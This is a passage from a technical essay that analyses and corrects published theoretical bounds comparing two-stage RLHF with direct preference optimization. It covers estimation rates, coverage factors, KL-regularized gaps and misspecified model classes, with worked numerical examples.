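The remaining quantity is the error of the fitted reward on the recorded pairs. Nika and colleagues take a bound on it from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, restate that lemma for linear rewards. In the notation used here, with probability at least 1 − δ,

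√( (ω* − ω̂) · (M_R + λI) (ω* − ω̂) ) ≤ C √( (d_R + log(1/δ))/(S_R² n) + λF² ),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the problem. Multiplying by 2Λ_R gives Theorem 4.1.

The lemma follows from a balance between curvature and noise, which is easiest to see with λ = 0. Let e be the root-mean-square error on the recorded pairs. The fitted weights ω̂ minimize the loss over a class that contains ω*, so their loss is no higher than the loss at ω*. Going from ω* to ω̂ changes the loss in two ways. Curvature raises it by at least S_R e²/2, and the slope at ω* can lower it by at most e times the size of the slope. The slope at ω* would be zero with unlimited data. With n comparisons, it is an average of n independent random errors, each of which is the difference between an outcome and its probability, multiplied by Δ_i. Its size, on the same scale as e, is about √(d_R/n)/2. The curvature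 term can't exceed the slope term, so S_R e²/2 is at most e√(d_R/n)/2, and therefore

e ≤ √(d_R/n)/S_R, approximately.

Chen and colleagues follow the same route and keep the constants. For linear rewards and λ = 0, their bound is

e ≤ (1/ζ) √( (d_R + 2√(d_R log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ))/n ),

where ζ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) over the recorded pairs and over all weights in the class. They present this as tighter than the lemma of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, because the term λF² in that lemma does not shrink as n grows. The comparison depends on holding λ fixed. Nika and colleagues allow any positive λ, and with λ = 1/n the older bound also falls like 1/√n. For linear rewards, the improvement is therefore in the constants and not in the rate.

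The difference is larger for nonlinear reward models, which are closer to the networks that developers train. For these models, the bound that Chen and colleagues attribute to Zhu, Jordan and Jiao includes a constant error that more data does not reduce. Chen and colleagues' own bound goes to zero as n grows, but it requires a large enough n and a small enough cap on the parameters. The largest permitted cap shrinks as the number of parameters grows.

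Chen and colleagues also bound the gap of the resulting policy by 2Λ_R times the weight error, when features have length at most 1. Their second stage has no KL penalty, so there is no D term. Because their constants are explicit, the bound can be calculated for specific cases. With ten reward features, reward differences of at most 1 (so ζ is at least 0.197), a 95% guarantee, and the best coverage that the length limit allows (Λ_R = 1.58), the bound on the gap is 0.87 with 10,000 comparisons and 0.087 with a million. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1, and the guarantee from 10,000 comparisons is almost uninformative even with ideal coverage and only ten features.

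### The proof for DPO

DPO does not fit a separate reward, so its proof starts from the identity that the regularized gap of any policy π equals β KL(π ‖ π*), averaged over prompts. The proof then applies this identity to the DPO policy.

For two log-linear policies, the divergence depends on a single function. Let A(θ) be the logarithm of the normalizing sum, log Σ exp(θ · ψ), averaged over prompts. The gradient of A at θ is the average policy feature vector under π_θ. If θ̃ is the weight vector that DPO returns and θ* is the weight vector of π*, then

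KL(π_θ̃ ‖ π_θ*) = A(θ*) − A(θ̃) − ∇A(θ̃) · (θ* − θ̃).

The right-hand side is the error from approximating A at θ* by its tangent at θ̃. A smooth function departs from its tangent by at most half its largest curvature times the squared distance. Nika and colleagues bound the curvature of A by 2, so the regularized gap is at most β‖θ̃ − θ*‖². (The curvature is in fact at most 1, because the second derivative of A is an average of covariance matrices of vectors no longer than 1.)

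The 1/n rate comes from the quadratic form. In the two-response example with β = 0.5, a uniform reference policy and a true reward weight of 1, π* has θ* = 2. If the estimated reward weight is one standard error too low, at 0.77, then θ̃ = 1.54 and the regularized gap is about 0.007. The bound β‖θ̃ − θ*‖² is 0.106, which is fifteen times larger but also quadratic in the error.

The remaining step is to bound ‖θ̃ − θ*‖². The comparisons determine θ̃ through logistic regression, which bounds the error in the recorded directions, and the inverse of M_P + λI converts this into a bound in all directions. For the regression bound, Nika and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues on estimating scores from pairwise comparisons. They state the error as order d/(βn), but their theorem requires d/(β²n), which the change of variables supports. The data determine the implicit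 reward weights β(θ − θ_μ) with squared error of order d_P/n, so the squared error in θ is of order d_P/(β²n). Multiplying by the β in front of the divergence gives the d_P/(βn) in Theorem 4.2.

The proof does not support the coverage factor in the theorem. The largest eigenvalue of (M_P + λI)⁻¹ is 1/(m_P + λ), where m_P is the smallest eigenvalue of M_P, and this equals Λ_P². Nika and colleagues carry the correct matrix norm through the proof and replace it by Λ_P in the last line. With the square restored, the DPO bound is

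Λ_P² d_P/(βn) + D.

The correction makes the bound larger whenever Λ_P exceeds 1. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.01, the factor is 100 instead of 10. When λ is negligible, Λ_P² is at least d_P/4, so Λ_P always exceeds 1 with more than four policy features, and the DPO bound grows at least like d_P²/(βn). Up to constants, the corrected bound is Λ_P²d_P/(βn), which is the square of the RLHF bound's form, Λ_P√(d_P/n), divided by β.

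Nika and colleagues omit a factor of β from the offset in their main text but include it in their appendix. With a log-linear reference policy, implementing the main-text formula shifts the fitted weights by (1/β − 1)θ_μ, regardless of the amount of data. For example, if μ produces response a 20% of the time and a wins 73 of 100 comparisons, then at β = 0.5 the correct loss gives π(a) = 0.65, while the loss with the misprinted offset gives 0.31. The theorem still holds because its proof uses the correct relation between r* and π*.

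The d_P + 1 in Theorem 4.2 could also be d_P. Nika and colleagues treat the offset as an additional regression variable, but its coefficient is known and does not need to be estimated.

### The constants that the DPO theorem leaves out

Theorem 4.2 has no counterpart to S_R, which makes the DPO bound look free of the exponential factor. But an appendix lemma by Nika and colleagues has the same expression multiplied by U/S_P, and their version of the theorem for sequential decisions defines the analogous constants. With a cap B on the policy weights, the multiplier there is

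(e^(2B) + e^(−2B) + 2)(e^B + e^(−B) + 2),

which is about 48 at B = 1 and about 9,000 at B = 3.

The problem gets worse at small β. The optimal policy has weights θ* = θ_μ + ω*/β, so the cap B must grow like 1/β for the policy class to contain π*. With a uniform reference policy, reward weights of length 1 and β = 0.1, B must be at least 10, and the multiplier is about 10¹³. A better analysis would avoid this, because the curvature of the DPO loss depends on differences in implicit reward, β(θ − θ_μ) · ψ, which stay the same size as β changes. With β in the exponents, the constant for DPO would be of the same kind as the one for RLHF.

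The DPO theorem also requires a minimum number of comparisons, proportional to the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of M_P. Those eigenvalues add up to at most 4, so if they are all positive, their reciprocals add up to at least d_P²/4. With β and B fixed, the theorem therefore applies only when n is at least of order d_P². Nika and colleagues' requirement has β in the denominator in the theorem but β² in the lemma behind it. The β² version is consistent with the change of variables.

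### Choosing the KL weight for DPO

The DPO bound contains β in two places. Since D is at most β KL(π_opt ‖ μ), the part of the unregularized gap due to the penalty grows with β. The estimation part, d_P/(βn), shrinks with β. Writing K for KL(π_opt ‖ μ) and setting Λ_P to 1, the bound is

βK + d_P/(βn).

For 100 policy features, 10,000 comparisons and K = 1, it has these values:

| KL weight β | Penalty part, βK | Estimation part, d_P/(βn) | Sum |
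|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

Ignoring K, the sum is smallest at β = √(d_P/n), the value that Nika and colleagues recommend, where both parts equal √(d_P/n). DPO's 1/n rate then becomes 1/√n, the same as RLHF's. This happens because the penalty has to shrink as the data grow, which makes the estimation term larger than it would be with a fixed penalty.

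With K and the corrected coverage factor included, the bound is smallest at β = Λ_P√(d_P/(nK)), where it equals 2Λ_P√(K d_P/n). It then depends on coverage in the same way as the RLHF bound, apart from the choice of features. If K is 13.8, the divergence in the earlier one-in-a-million example, and d_P and n have the table's values, the best β is 0.027 and the bound is 0.74, compared with 1.48 at β = 0.1.

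The recommended √(d_P/n) minimizes an upper bound on the gap, but it may not minimize the gap itself, since the true estimation error may be much smaller than the bound.

Nika and colleagues also give a sharper bound on D for DPO (Lemma 4.3):

D ≤ β KL(π_opt ‖ μ) − β KL(π* ‖ μ) + a remainder of order d_P/n^(3/2).

The remainder would be negligible, but Nika and colleagues' derivation has another term, 2√(log(4/δ)/(2n)), which the lemma omits. With 10,000 comparisons and a 95% guarantee, the missing term is 0.03, whereas d_P/n^(3/2) is 0.0001 for 100 features. The omission matters because the unregularized gap varies by an amount of order 1/√n at a fixed β. In the two-response example, the estimate of 0.77 lowers π(a) from 0.88 to 0.82, which raises the unregularized gap from 0.12 to 0.18 but the regularized gap only from 0 to 0.007. So the 1/n rate in Theorem 4.2 applies to the regularized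 gap, and D adds a 1/√n error to the unregularized gap, which is the measure they report.

### Which bound is smaller?

For a fixed β and equal dimensions, the two estimation terms are equal when n = d/β². With 100 features, β = 0.1 and both coverage factors set to 1, they are:

| Comparisons n | RLHF term, √(d/n) | DPO term, d/(βn) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
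| 100,000 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |

The crossing point moves when the dimensions differ. With 100 reward features and 1,000 policy features, the DPO term becomes smaller only after a million comparisons. These figures compare only the guarantees. Both methods return the same policy on every row of the table when they use the same features and neither has side constraints.

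From these terms, Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO has the smaller gap when n is much larger than d, and RLHF when n is smaller than d. The claim about small samples has little content, because the RLHF term √(d/n) is above 1 when n < d, and no gap can exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The coverage factor also makes the bound uninformative. Since n comparisons span at most n directions, M_R has a zero eigenvalue when n < d, which makes Λ_R = 1/√λ. The λF² term alone then contributes F to the bound, whatever λ is, and every policy already meets that guarantee because the reward ω · φ can't exceed F.

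The argument about dimension is stronger. RLHF uses labels only to fit the reward, so if the reward needs few features and the policy needs many, a bound that depends on d_R can be much smaller than one that depends on d_P. Nika and colleagues expect this mostly in sequential problems such as control tasks, where a simple reward can require a complicated policy. They therefore extend both theorems to decision processes in which each action leads to a known next state and annotators compare whole trajectories. The extended bounds have the same form, with d_P replaced by the dimension of a log-linear model of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there.

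The extension of DPO is hard to use because its loss needs the reference policy's visitation frequencies, which are generally difficult to compute. Nika and colleagues suggest treating the resulting offset as a number to tune, but the offset differs for each pair of trajectories, so a single number could not replace it in general.

### What happens when training stops early?

The bounds so far assume a perfect solver. Nika and colleagues also analyze gradient methods that run for t steps and find that the extra error shrinks geometrically. For gradient descent on the reward-model loss (Theorem 5.1), the squared error relative to the exact minimizer is of order (1 − 1/n)^t. For stage two (Theorem 5.2), the shortfall in penalized value is of order e^(−(t−1))/β, using a gradient step that they rescale by the policy features. For gradient descent on the DPO loss (Theorem 5.3), the squared error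 is of order (1 − β/n)^t/β. Adding these to the exact-optimization bounds gives regularized gaps of order

RLHF: √(d_R/n) + (1 − 1/n)^t + e^(−t)/β,

DPO: d_P/(βn) + (1 − β/n)^t/β.

The appendix does not support the slower rate that these formulas give for DPO. At β = 0.1, they imply that DPO's error shrinks one tenth as fast per step as in reward fitting, so DPO needs ten times as many steps. The rate comes from the ratio of two constants, and Nika and colleagues lose a factor of β when they compute the numerator. With the factor restored, both constants are proportional to β², and the DPO rate becomes (1 − c/n)^t, where c does not shrink with β. This agrees with the change of variables, which shows that DPO training follows the same path as reward-model training when the features are shared and the step size is proportional to 1/β².

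The proofs of Theorems 5.1 and 5.3 also have a more serious flaw. They depend on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to be large whenever the loss is far above its minimum. To establish it, Nika and colleagues claim that the squared gradient is always above a fixed positive number, which is false because the gradient is zero at any minimum inside the allowed region. In the two-response example with 73 wins and F = 1, this happens at ω = 0.995. The mistake comes from adding up the squared contributions of individual comparisons, which ignores that wins and losses can cancel.

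Convergence is still geometric when the pairs cover every feature direction. The loss then has a curvature of at least S_R m_R in every direction on the allowed region. By a standard result for convex functions, each step of gradient descent with a suitable step size multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − S_R m_R. This factor depends on coverage and not directly on n. In the two-response example it is about 0.895, whereas 1 − 1/n is 0.99 for 100 comparisons.

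Theorem 5.2 rests on a much stronger assumption, that the policy feature vectors of all responses to all sampled prompts are linearly independent. This requires d_P to be at least nY, where Y is the number of possible responses. Nika and colleagues call the assumption unrestrictive because one can always construct features that satisfy it. But when it holds, the DPO term d_P/(βn) is at least Y/β, which is above 1 for every β below 2. The convergence result for RLHF and a useful guarantee for DPO therefore can't both hold at the values of β considered here.

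The rate e^(−t) in Theorem 5.2 also omits a constant. The appendix has e^(−C(t−1)), with

C = (1/Y) exp( −1/β − 4(B + 1/β)√Y ).

With two responses, B = 1 and β = 1, C is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the error is guaranteed to fall by a factor of e only after roughly 445,000 steps. At β = 0.1, C is about 2 × 10⁻³², so the guarantee is useless for any feasible amount of training. Stage two may converge much faster in practice, but Theorem 5.2 does not prove that it does.

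## Is the faster rate proved for direct preference optimization a real advantage?

The 1/n rate for DPO holds, but it comes from the KL penalty, not from skipping the reward model. Two-stage RLHF has the same rate at a fixed KL weight. Nika and colleagues prove a slower rate for RLHF because their RLHF proof treats the effect of reward errors more crudely than their DPO proof does.

### One error, measured in two ways

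Suppose the reward and the policy share d features and a coverage factor Λ, and let ε = Λ√(d/n) be the typical error of the fitted reward. Up to constants, the RLHF bound on the regularized gap is ε, and the DPO bound, with its coverage factor corrected, is ε²/β. Both methods return the same policy under the change of variables, so each bound holds for both. The best available guarantee for either method is therefore the smaller of ε and ε²/β.

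The DPO bound is smaller when ε is below β. With Λ = 1, this happens when n exceeds d/β², where the two published bounds cross. The DPO proof becomes sharper than the RLHF proof at that sample size, but neither method overtakes the other. Shi and colleagues quote rates of d_P/n for DPO and √(d_R/n) for RLHF, but they also remark that sample complexity does not differ when features are shared. Both statements can be true only if the RLHF rate is loose.

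The two-response example shows where the RLHF proof loses accuracy. The example uses β = 0.5, a uniform reference policy, a true reward weight of 1 and a fitted weight of 0.77. The proof multiplies the weight error, 0.23, by the difference between the average features of π* and of the returned policy, 0.057. The product, 0.013, is about twice the true regularized gap of 0.007. The proof then replaces 0.057 with 2, the largest value the difference could ever have, which gives a bound of 0.46. The feature difference shrinks in proportion to the weight error, so the true product falls with the square of the error, while the bound falls only in proportion to it.

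### The regularized gap as a variance

The identity behind the DPO proof, that the regularized gap of a policy π equals β KL(π ‖ π*), holds for any policy. It therefore also applies to the policy π̂ from two-stage RLHF. Let h = r̂ − r* be the error of the fitted reward. If stage two is exact, π̂ is proportional to π* · exp(h/β). Now consider the policies

π_s ∝ π* · exp(s h/β), for s between 0 and 1,

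which start at π* and end at π̂. For one prompt, let k(s) be the logarithm of the average of exp(s h/β) over responses from π*. Its first derivative is the mean of h/β under π_s, and its second derivative is the variance of h under π_s, divided by β². Writing out the divergence and integrating by parts gives

KL(π̂ ‖ π*) = k′(1) − k(1) = ∫₀¹ s k″(s) ds.

Multiplying by β turns this into the regularized gap,

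(1/β) ∫₀¹ s Var_{π_s}(h) ds.

The weights s integrate to 1/2, so the gap equals Var(h)/(2β). The variance is under some policy π_s between the optimal and the learned one, and is averaged over prompts.

In the example, h is −0.23 for the first response and 0 for the second. The variance of h is 0.0055 under π* and 0.0077 under π̂. With 2β = 1, the gap must lie between these two variances, and it does.

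Adding a constant does not change a variance, so an error that adds the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not affect the gap. This is useful with comparison data, which cannot determine such constants. The variance is also quadratic in h, so a reward error of order 1/√n produces a gap of order 1/n.

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) derives nearly the same formula in a different way. Its Lemma 3.9 gives the gap as Var(h)/β, with the variance taken under a policy for a reward between r̂ and r*. This value is too large because the lemma omits a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that appears in the proof. In the example, the lemma would give a gap between 0.011 and 0.015 instead of 0.007. The error doesn't affect the paper's theorems, which use the formula only as an upper bound.

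### The common large-sample value

Neither Nika and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues calculate the size of the gap when n is large. It can be derived from just the variance formula and the standard theory of logistic regression, as shown below.

For a linear reward, h = (ω̂ − ω*) · φ. Once the reward errors are small compared with β, every π_s is close to π*, and the gap is approximately

(ω̂ − ω*) · C(ω̂ − ω*) / (2β),

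where C is the covariance matrix of the features under π*, averaged over prompts. Let I now denote the Fisher information of one comparison (and not the identity matrix), which is the average of p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ over the recorded pairs, where Δ is a pair's feature difference and p the probability that its first response wins. Maximum likelihood has no bias to leading order, and its errors have covariance I⁻¹/n. The average regularized gap is therefore approximately

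tr(I⁻¹C) / (2βn),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

This formula reproduces the published DPO rate in a simple case. Suppose both responses in each pair are independent draws from μ, and all rewards are small compared with both 1 and β. Each response is then preferred with probability close to 1/2, so p(1 − p) is about 1/4. The average of ΔΔᵀ is twice the feature covariance under μ, so I is about half of that covariance. Small rewards also keep π* close to μ, so C is close to the same covariance. The trace is then about 2d, and the gap is about d/(βn) for both two-stage RLHF and DPO.

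In the two-response example, I = 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197 and C = 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105. With β = 0.5 and 100 comparisons, the formula gives a gap of about 0.005. Averaging the exact gap over all possible win counts also gives about 0.005, so the approximation is good at this sample size.

| Comparisons n | Form of the RLHF bound, √(d/n) | Form of the DPO bound, d/(βn) | Large-sample value, both methods |
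|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.0000005 |

The factor 1/β in the DPO rate is also a worst case. As β falls, π* concentrates on the best response, and C shrinks. With 10,000 comparisons, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 raises d/(βn) from 0.0002 to 0.001, but the large-sample value falls from 0.00005 to about 0.0000001, because at β = 0.1 the optimal policy almost never gives the worse response. The full factor of 1/β applies only when several responses have rewards within about β of each other.

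When the dimensions differ, the formula supports one of Nika and colleagues' conclusions and undermines another. Suppose the policy features can express every reward feature and more, and both model classes contain the truth. The same formula then holds for DPO, with policy features in place of reward features. Adding unneeded parameters to a correct model never makes its fitted values more accurate at large n, so DPO's average gap is at least as large as RLHF's. In the small-reward case, the gap is d_P/(βn) for DPO and d_R/(βn) for RLHF.

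This supports their argument that a simple reward favors RLHF, but contradicts their suggestion that DPO overtakes RLHF given enough comparisons. With 100 reward features, 1,000 policy features and β = 0.1, the published bounds both equal 0.01 at a million comparisons. The large-sample formula gives a gap of 0.01 for DPO and 0.001 for RLHF at that point, and DPO's gap remains ten times as large as the number of comparisons grows.

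### Fast rates proved for two-stage RLHF

Zhao and colleagues trace the slow rate to the habit of analyzing RLHF like an ordinary bandit problem, in which a learner picks actions and sees noisy rewards. Such an analysis discards the KL penalties, as the RLHF proof of Nika and colleagues does, and bounds the gap by the average size of the reward error. Guaranteeing a gap of g then takes on the order of 1/g² comparisons. Zhao and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/(βg) comparisons are enough when g is small.

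Their main upper bound uses an extra round of labeling. Annotators first compare m pairs of responses from the reference policy, and the learner fits a reward and computes the matching policy. Annotators then compare n further pairs from that intermediate policy, and the learner refits the reward on all the data. If L is the logarithm of the number of reward functions needed to approximate the whole class, which plays the role of d, and D² measures how poorly the reference policy covers the class, the two rounds need, up to constants,

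m = e^B D² L/β² and n = e^B L/(βg)

comparisons, where B is the largest possible reward.

The first round is needed to bring the reward error below β for every response. After that, none of the policies π_s between π* and π̂ gives a response more than e⁴ (about 55) times the probability that the intermediate policy gives it. The variance under π_s is then at most a constant factor larger than the squared reward error on data the learner can collect. The fast rate therefore requires a minimum sample size that grows like 1/β². At β = 0.1 and D² = 100, on the order of the best coverage possible with 100 linear features, D²/β² is already 10,000 before the other factors. In the corresponding lemma for numerical ratings, the constant is 128, which raises the requirement above a million.

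The 1/n rate holds without the second round, though that round improves the dependence on coverage. For a single batch of comparisons from μ, let C_μ be the largest ratio of a response's probability under any policy π_s to its probability under μ. The variance of h under π_s is then at most C_μ times its variance under μ, which is of order L/n. So for ordinary two-stage RLHF on a fixed dataset, the gap is at most of order C_μL/(βn). Zhao and colleagues state a similar bound, with a multiplicative coverage factor, as a corollary.

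They also prove that no method can do much better. For β below 1/4, their Theorem 4.6 implies that with n comparisons the regularized gap on some problem is at least of order

min( √(L/n), L/(βn) ).

Nika and colleagues assign RLHF the rate √(d/n) and DPO the rate d/(βn), but in the following construction these are two regimes of one limit that applies to both methods. There are M prompts with two responses each, and the reference policy is uniform. On each prompt, one response has a reward higher by c, and which one it is varies from prompt to prompt. The learner has about n/M comparisons per prompt, so it can't reliably identify the better response if c is below about √(M/n). If it hedges by giving each response half the time, its gap is about c²/(8β) when c is much smaller than β, and about c/2 when c is much larger. Substituting c = √(M/n) gives M/(βn) in the first case and √(M/n) in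 the second. The rewards form a linear class with one weight per prompt, so M is the dimension d.

Zhao and colleagues prove their upper bounds for an explicit reward model and leave out DPO. They argue that a developer can clip or normalize a reward model to keep its output below B, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no such bound, which makes overfitting more likely. Their point is fair in practice, but when the reward model and the policy share features, the difference comes from the added constraint rather than the method, since a developer could limit the implicit reward in the same way.

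The paper includes a small simulation with prompts drawn from a sphere, five possible responses, rewards with ten parameters per response and a uniform reference policy. Over ten runs, splitting the comparisons between the two rounds gave a much smaller gap than drawing all of them from the reference policy. The number of comparisons needed depended strongly on the KL weight. The simulation does not include DPO.

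Later work confirms that the fast rate is a property of the penalized objective. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) covers Bradley–Terry comparisons, for fixed datasets and for data collected during training. It cites earlier results that need on the order of 1/g samples when the data cover one good policy. For online learning, it cites results in which the total shortfall over T rounds grows only as log T. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes coverage of the optimal policy alone as necessary and sufficient for learning in this setting, which fits the appearance of π* in the matrix C.

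*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) extends the 1/g result to a penalty with the two policies swapped, KL(μ ‖ π). Its lower bounds show that the slow rate returns when the penalty is weak, as it does for the usual KL(π ‖ μ).

### How much the fast rate is worth in true reward

The 1/n rate applies only once the regularized gap is below about β. At that point the penalty may lower true reward by more than estimation error does, because π* can fall short of the best true reward by up to β KL(π_opt ‖ μ). In the two-response example at β = 0.5, the penalty lowers true reward by 0.12, while 100 comparisons leave a regularized gap of only 0.005, and further comparisons reduce only that gap.

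To keep the true-reward shortfall to at most g, β has to fall to about g/K, where K is KL(π_opt ‖ μ). The requirement L/(βg) then becomes K·L/g², so both methods return to the slow rate, as DPO did at the β that Nika and colleagues recommend.

### The lower bound claimed for RLHF

Nika and colleagues write their RLHF rate with Θ, so they claim that the regularized gap can be as large as Λ_R√(d_R/n). Their DPO theorem rules this out when the features are shared, n is large and β is fixed, because RLHF and DPO then produce the same policy.

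The error is in how Nika and colleagues obtain the lower bound. Their appendix takes it from Theorem 3.10 of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, which states that for any rule for turning comparisons into a policy, some problem with coverage factor at most Λ has an unregularized gap of at least order Λ√(d/n). Nika and colleagues then set the reference policy equal to the optimal policy π_opt. This makes the discrepancy D zero or negative, so a lower bound on the unregularized gap would carry over to the regularized one.

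The learner knows the reference policy μ, so if μ is optimal, the learner can return it and have an unregularized gap of zero without using any comparisons. Two-stage RLHF does this automatically, because a policy that always gives the best response assigns probability zero to every other response, and multiplying zero by exp(r̂/β) leaves it at zero. If μ is instead the same for every problem in the class, it can't be optimal for all of them, and the step from the unregularized to the regularized gap fails for the problems where it isn't.

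Repairing the argument would not separate the two methods either, because a lower bound for every rule also applies to DPO. The lower bound that Nika and colleagues give for DPO comes from a constructed set of features on which DPO's regularized gap is at least of order d_P/(βn). RLHF returns the same policy on those features, so it has the same gap.

A lower bound of order √(d/n) is also for the hardest problem at each n, and that problem changes as n grows. In the construction with M prompts, the reward difference c shrinks like 1/√n. On a fixed problem, the error can fall much faster. In the two-response example, RLHF with β = 0 picks the worse response only if that response wins at least half of the comparisons, which happens less than once in a million runs with 100 comparisons.

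### Fewer comparisons than features

Nika and colleagues' remaining claim is that RLHF has the smaller gap when n is below d, but their RLHF bound there is already above 1, the largest possible gap. A better benchmark than 1 is the regularized gap of the reference policy μ, which uses none of the comparisons. This gap is β log Z minus the average reward under μ, averaged over prompts. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, it is at most 1/(8β). At β = 0.5 that limit is 0.25, and μ has a gap of 0.22 in the two-response example.

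A useful guarantee has to be below both 1 and 1/(8β). With coverage factors of 1 and no other constants, which flatters both methods, this requires:

| KL weight β | RLHF bound, √(d/n) | DPO bound, d/(βn) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | n above d | n above 10d |
| 0.5 | n above 16d | n above 8d |
| 1 | n above 64d | n above 8d |

When n is below d, neither bound improves on returning the reference policy at any value of β. The ranking of the two methods in that range therefore compares two guarantees that a learner could match without any data.

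Whether n is below d also depends on which parameters d includes. With 10,000 comparisons, n is larger than the 4,096 features that feed the scoring head of a LLaMA 7B reward model, but far smaller than the 7 billion weights adjusted when training the whole network. The linear theory describes the first case. Even there, at β = 0.1, the RLHF form √(d/n) is 0.64 and the DPO form d/(βn) is 4.1, so neither bound helps much in predicting which policy will be better.

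## What if the model classes cannot represent the true reward or the best policy?

The error rates so far assume that the reward class contains the true reward and that the policy class contains π*. If either assumption fails, some error can remain no matter how many comparisons the annotators supply. This error enters the two methods at different points, because RLHF fits its reward class to the comparisons and DPO fits its policy class to them.

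Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO with unlimited data and perfect solvers, scoring policies by the KL-penalized value V_β. The methods perform equally well when the reward class can represent the true reward and the policy class can represent the best policy. If only the policy class falls short, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward class falls short, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If both fall short, the methods perform equally well when the two classes express the same rewards, and otherwise either can do better.

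### An example with three responses

Shi and colleagues prove the strict gaps with one small example. A prompt has three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards 1, 1 and 0. Their features are (1, 0) for a, (0, 1) for b, and the midpoint (½, ½) for c. The reference policy is uniform and β = 0.1. Any linear reward on these features gives c the average of its rewards for a and b, so it cannot rate both a and b above c.

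The best unrestricted policy splits its probability between a and b and almost never gives c. Its true reward is nearly 1, its KL divergence from μ is log(3/2), about 0.41, and its penalized value is 0.96.

The next case restricts the policy to be log-linear in these features but lets the reward class contain every reward. Up to a shared constant, the policy's scores for a, b and c are x/2, −x/2 and 0, so the single number x determines the policy. RLHF recovers the true reward from the comparisons and then optimizes x. No x makes both a and b likely, so RLHF puts nearly all the probability on one of them. At x = 20, a has probability 0.99995. The divergence is then log 3, about 1.10, and the value is 0.89. The shortfall of 0.07 equals β log 2, the extra penalty for having to choose between two equally good responses.

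DPO has to fit the comparisons through x. Annotators split evenly between a and b and prefer each to c 73% of the time. Moving x above zero improves the prediction for a against c, but it worsens the prediction for b against c by more and wrongly predicts a preference between a and b. The DPO loss is therefore lowest at x = 0, the uniform policy, whose value is 0.67. DPO would return the same policy if the rewards were 100, 100 and 0. Sharpening the policy after training doesn't help, since its implicit reward is zero for every response.

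The result reverses if the reward is linear in the midpoint features and the policy can take any form. Fitting the reward model is the same regression as before, and the fitted reward is also zero. Stage two then has nothing to optimize and returns the uniform policy, while DPO recovers π* exactly.

| Class limited to the midpoint features | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Policy only | 0.89 | 0.67 |
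| Reward only | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The general proofs use similar reasoning. With a correct reward class and unlimited data, stage two maximizes the true penalized value over the policy class. With a correct policy class, π* minimizes the DPO loss.

The size of the gap depends on β. Differentiating the value with respect to x shows that the uniform policy is the best log-linear policy in this example when β is at least 1/3. RLHF then also returns the uniform policy, so the methods tie at 0.67.

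### Which class is more likely to be wrong?

When the policy and the reward model are the same size, Shi and colleagues expect the policy class to be the weaker one, because a policy that writes token by token has a harder function to represent. Suppose a response earns 1 if it ends well and 0 otherwise. Under μ, the first token is A or B with equal probability, and a good ending follows A 10% of the time and B 50% of the time. At β = 0.1, π* starts with B about five times as often as with A. The reward model only has to recognize a good ending, but the policy also has to learn how likely μ is to reach one from each first token.

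Reward models are often smaller than policies, though, as in InstructGPT, and a small reward model may miss things that a large policy can represent. These two considerations conflict, so the theory does not predict which case applies to a given project.

### When both classes are wrong

If both classes are misspecified, the comparison depends on the reward class and the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express. When the two sets are the same, the methods perform equally well, as they do with shared features. When one set contains the other, Shi and colleagues construct some environments where RLHF performs better and others where DPO does.

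When the policy class is richer than the reward class, either method can win. DPO wins if the reward class has the midpoint features and the policy class contains every policy except π*, because DPO can come arbitrarily close to π* while RLHF stays at a value of 0.67. RLHF wins in a stranger case, where the policies are log-linear in the midpoint features and the reward class contains a single function, with rewards of 0.1, −0.1 and 0. RLHF then learns nothing from the comparisons and returns a, b and c with probabilities 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Its value is 0.73, compared with 0.67 for DPO, because its fixed reward happens to favor a good response.

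RLHF outperforms DPO when the reward class is made richer by adding the reward (2, 2, 0) to the midpoint rewards. This reward exaggerates the true one but fits the comparisons better than any midpoint reward, and it raises RLHF's value to 0.89. Shi and colleagues make DPO outperform RLHF by allowing only policies with x of at least 20. DPO picks x = 20, while RLHF picks x of about 40 because its reward is twice the true reward. DPO's value is strictly higher, but only by about 0.000005, and both values round to 0.8901.

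These constructions rule out a general ranking, but they are too contrived to indicate how often each method does better. In the environment with a single fixed reward, DPO's implicit reward fits the comparisons better than RLHF's fixed reward, yet DPO's policy is worse. This qualifies the principle Shi and colleagues draw from this part of their analysis, that the better reward model gives the better policy. In an appendix, they show that the gradient of the true penalized value matches that of a squared error in reward differences, measured on pairs drawn from the policy that the reward produces. Maximum likelihood weights the pairs differently, so a higher likelihood need not mean a better policy when the model class is misspecified.

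### What can fresh comparisons repair?

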